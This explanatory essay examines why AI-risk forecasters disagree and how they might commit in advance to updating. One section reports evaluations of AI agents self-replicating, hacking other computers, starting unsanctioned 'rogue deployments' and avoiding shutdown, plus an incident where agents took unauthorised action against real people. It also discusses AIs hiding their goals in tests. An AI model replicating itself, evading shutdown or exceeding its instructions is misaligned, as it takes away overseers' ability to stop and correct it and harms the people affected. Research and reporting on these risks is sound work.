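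"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, which is far worse than the event Ann and Ben are arguing about, the death of a tenth of humanity. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. That outcome is also worse than the one Ann and Ben are arguing about, yet the sceptics' median is ten times Ben's 0.1%. His estimate is therefore low even compared with those of the people most likely to agree with him.

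Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against a lack of engagement or understanding between the two sides, because each could summarise the other's best arguments well. Different expectations about the years up to 2030 explained little. Longer-term expectations and broader differences in outlook, such as how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, explained more.

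The long-term forecasts are the most surprising part of the results. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The researchers also asked about a wider set of severe outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being:

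| Median chance of at least one severe outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Many sceptics thought dangerous AI would arrive too late to cause the worst harms this century, because robots would lag behind software and people would take decades to adopt new systems. Ben can't rely on this reason as much as they did, because he has agreed to assume that AI will match the best humans at both physical and mental work by 2030.

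Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary discussed why the concerned group put more weight on arguments with many steps. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, and so needs a longer argument than someone who doesn't. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one is probably wrong too if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. Ann's argument may need to be long, but that doesn't make it more reliable.

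Values didn't seem to divide the two groups. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a very different source. It used language models to extract the arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts, and only 11% about what is good or bad. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

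Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, evidence could narrow most of the dispute. It would have to address causes, such as what happens when people try to correct a misbehaving AI, rather than just show that AI has become more capable.

### Two measures of a crux

The collaboration produced about 250 ideas for questions that would have answers by 2030, and participants made forecasts on the most promising. For each question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the probability of an existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues used the averaging rule to calculate the probability of catastrophe each participant would give after a "no".

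**Value of information** measures how much a person should expect to learn from the answer to a question. It multiplies the size of each possible change in their forecast by the chance of that change, so an event that would change the forecast a lot still scores low if the person considers it almost impossible. Size is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. For example, a question would be at the lower end of that range for someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance if they think "yes" is 20% likely and would move to about 6% after a "yes" and about 30% after a "no".

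**Value of discrimination** measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

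Two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael, show how it works:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 |

The geometric mean of their odds puts the chance of a "yes" at 22%. Weighting the gap after a "yes" by 22% and the gap after a "no" by 78% gives an expected gap about one percentage point smaller than the current one. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, this closes about 5% of the disagreement, and the question was one of the best cruxes anyone found.

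Blake and Yael can expect the gap to narrow only because Blake thinks a "no" is more likely than Yael does, and a "no" would reassure her. By the averaging rule, Yael doesn't expect her own estimate to change on average, so if Blake shared her 31.5%, neither would expect the gap to shrink. Ann and Ben also expect different results from Ann's test of hidden goals. If Ben accepts her chances for the result, he gives the developers a 50% chance of success, while she gives them 14%. He therefore expects the test to lower her estimate to 79% on average.

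Other questions could drive people further apart. One asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would, by 2030, halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Both groups expected the researchers not to do this, so the probable result was that the concerned participants would become a little more worried and the gap would widen.

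The two groups would mostly learn from different developments. Apart from the views of experts like themselves, the concerned participants would learn most from a war between major powers, evidence of dangerous abilities in AI, or a convincing theoretical solution to the alignment problem. The sceptics would learn most from new technologies that could kill everyone, an AI that swung an election on its own initiative, or developers having to shut down an expensive system because it had sought power. A theoretical solution would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 2% and leave the median sceptic's at 0.10%. Faster US economic growth, though often discussed in arguments about AI, was uninformative for the median member of both groups.

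### What has happened since

The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown has four years left, but we already have evidence on parts of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models in the third quarter of 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

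The evidence from 2026 is more worrying. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust. METR expected them to become considerably harder to stop within months.

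Palisade Research then showed agents hacking into other computers and setting up working copies of a model there. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The researchers used weakly defended computers and told the agents which ones to attack. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and says that moving files as large as an AI model through a company's network would attract attention. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported that stronger models could complete the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests.

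One event, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, happened outside a simulation. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access enabled and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This is evidence that agents will exceed their instructions, but not that they can resist being stopped, because staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

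None of these findings shows all three abilities in the wild, so the answer isn't yet "yes". But a "yes" by 2030 now looks much more likely than the 1% that the median sceptic gave it in 2023. That sceptic expected to put the risk at 1% after a "yes" and 0.1% after a "no". If they now think "yes" and "no" are equally likely, they should already move to 0.55% under the averaging rule. The concerned group's median would barely change, because it was 25% after a "yes" and about 23% after a "no".

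AI's progress in mathematics has also been dramatic, but by the participants' own account it is weak evidence about catastrophe. One of the 2023 questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic said that a "yes" would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would have become slightly less worried.

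Opinion has changed modestly over the past year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked its panel how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8.

| Mean expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved. But 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, and 11% fell by more than a point. The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not its danger, so a person could move from 7 to 9 because they expect AI to cure most diseases. A single rise isn't a sign of bad reasoning, but if the superforecasters go up again every year, they will be repeating the pattern that Carlsmith noticed. They should then ask what they expect to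 say in 2028 and consider saying it now.

### Committing in advance

After an event, people can nearly always find a reason why it fits their view. Of the 22 participants in the 2023 collaboration, ten thought a catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four thought the growth would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI was becoming dangerous. Either reading is defensible, so a person needs to choose one before seeing the growth figures.

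A commitment that would bind Ann or Ben has four parts:

1. List a few observations that bear on the disputed claim, preferably ones for which the two sides expect different results.
2. Write down the two probabilities behind each observation's likelihood ratio, and check that the possible later credences average to the current one.
3. Set a date, and name someone neutral to judge what happened.
4. Name at least one result that would count against the view, and the credence that one would then hold.

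Suppose Ann and Ben adopt both of the earlier tests, agree on the chances, and treat the results as independent. They can then write down where each will stand at the end of 2028:

| Developers find the goals? | An AI escapes? | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 52% | 0.01% |
| Yes | Yes | 97% | 0.4% |
| No | No | 91% | 0.1% |
| No | Yes | 99.7% | 3.5% |

The first row is the worst result for Ann and the last is the worst for Ben, but neither would make them agree. Both multiply their odds by the same ratios, so their odds will always differ by a factor of about 9,000, and only a long run of results in one direction could bring their probabilities close together. Still, moving to 52% would be a large concession for Ann, as would moving to 3.5% for Ben, and each has agreed to make that concession before knowing whether it will be necessary.

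If Ann later realises that the probabilities she wrote down were foolish, she should change them and say so. Carlsmith warns against sticking to an old number for the sake of consistency, and thinks it better just to say "oops". The written record is still useful because others can see that she changed her probabilities and whether she did so only after an unwelcome result.

### How people avoid changing their minds

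One way to make a view untestable is to explain away every result. If an AI misbehaves in a test, Ann says this proves the danger, and if it behaves well, she says it is hiding its intentions. Ben says good behaviour proves AI is safe and bad behaviour proves only that the test was artificial. Carlsmith recalls hearing someone say in 2018 that they would accept experimental evidence for worry but only theoretical arguments for comfort. The averaging rule forbids treating evidence this way, because if one result would raise a credence, its absence has to lower it.

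Good and bad test results needn't change Ann's view by the same amount. Suppose a dangerous AI would behave well in 90% of tests and a safe one in 99%. Bad behaviour then multiplies the odds of danger by 10, while good behaviour reduces them by only about 9%. If Ann's claim depended entirely on whether this AI was dangerous, a good result would lower her confidence from 90% to about 89%. She can treat good behaviour as weak evidence, but if she treats bad behaviour as proof, she can't dismiss good behaviour entirely.

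People can also easily choose tests that both sides expect to pass. Suppose Ann says she would doubt her view if AI stopped improving next year, and Ben says he would doubt his if AI killed a tenth of humanity by 2028. Ben also expects AI to improve, and even Ann probably doesn't expect the catastrophe that soon, so each will pass their own test and learn almost nothing. Before accepting a test, each should ask the other to predict the result, and look for another test if the predictions match.

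People have been warning about AI for decades and nothing terrible has happened, but how much weight Ben should give this depends on when they said the danger would come. Under rapid progress, the expert panel's median chance of catastrophe was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. If 2030 passes safely, someone who accepted both figures should lower their estimate for 2100 from 10% to about 9%. Ann should go from 90% to 89% if she spreads her risk over time in the same proportions. A pessimist who had put 70% on the next three years and 90% on the whole century would have to drop to 67% after three safe years, and should write that number down now.
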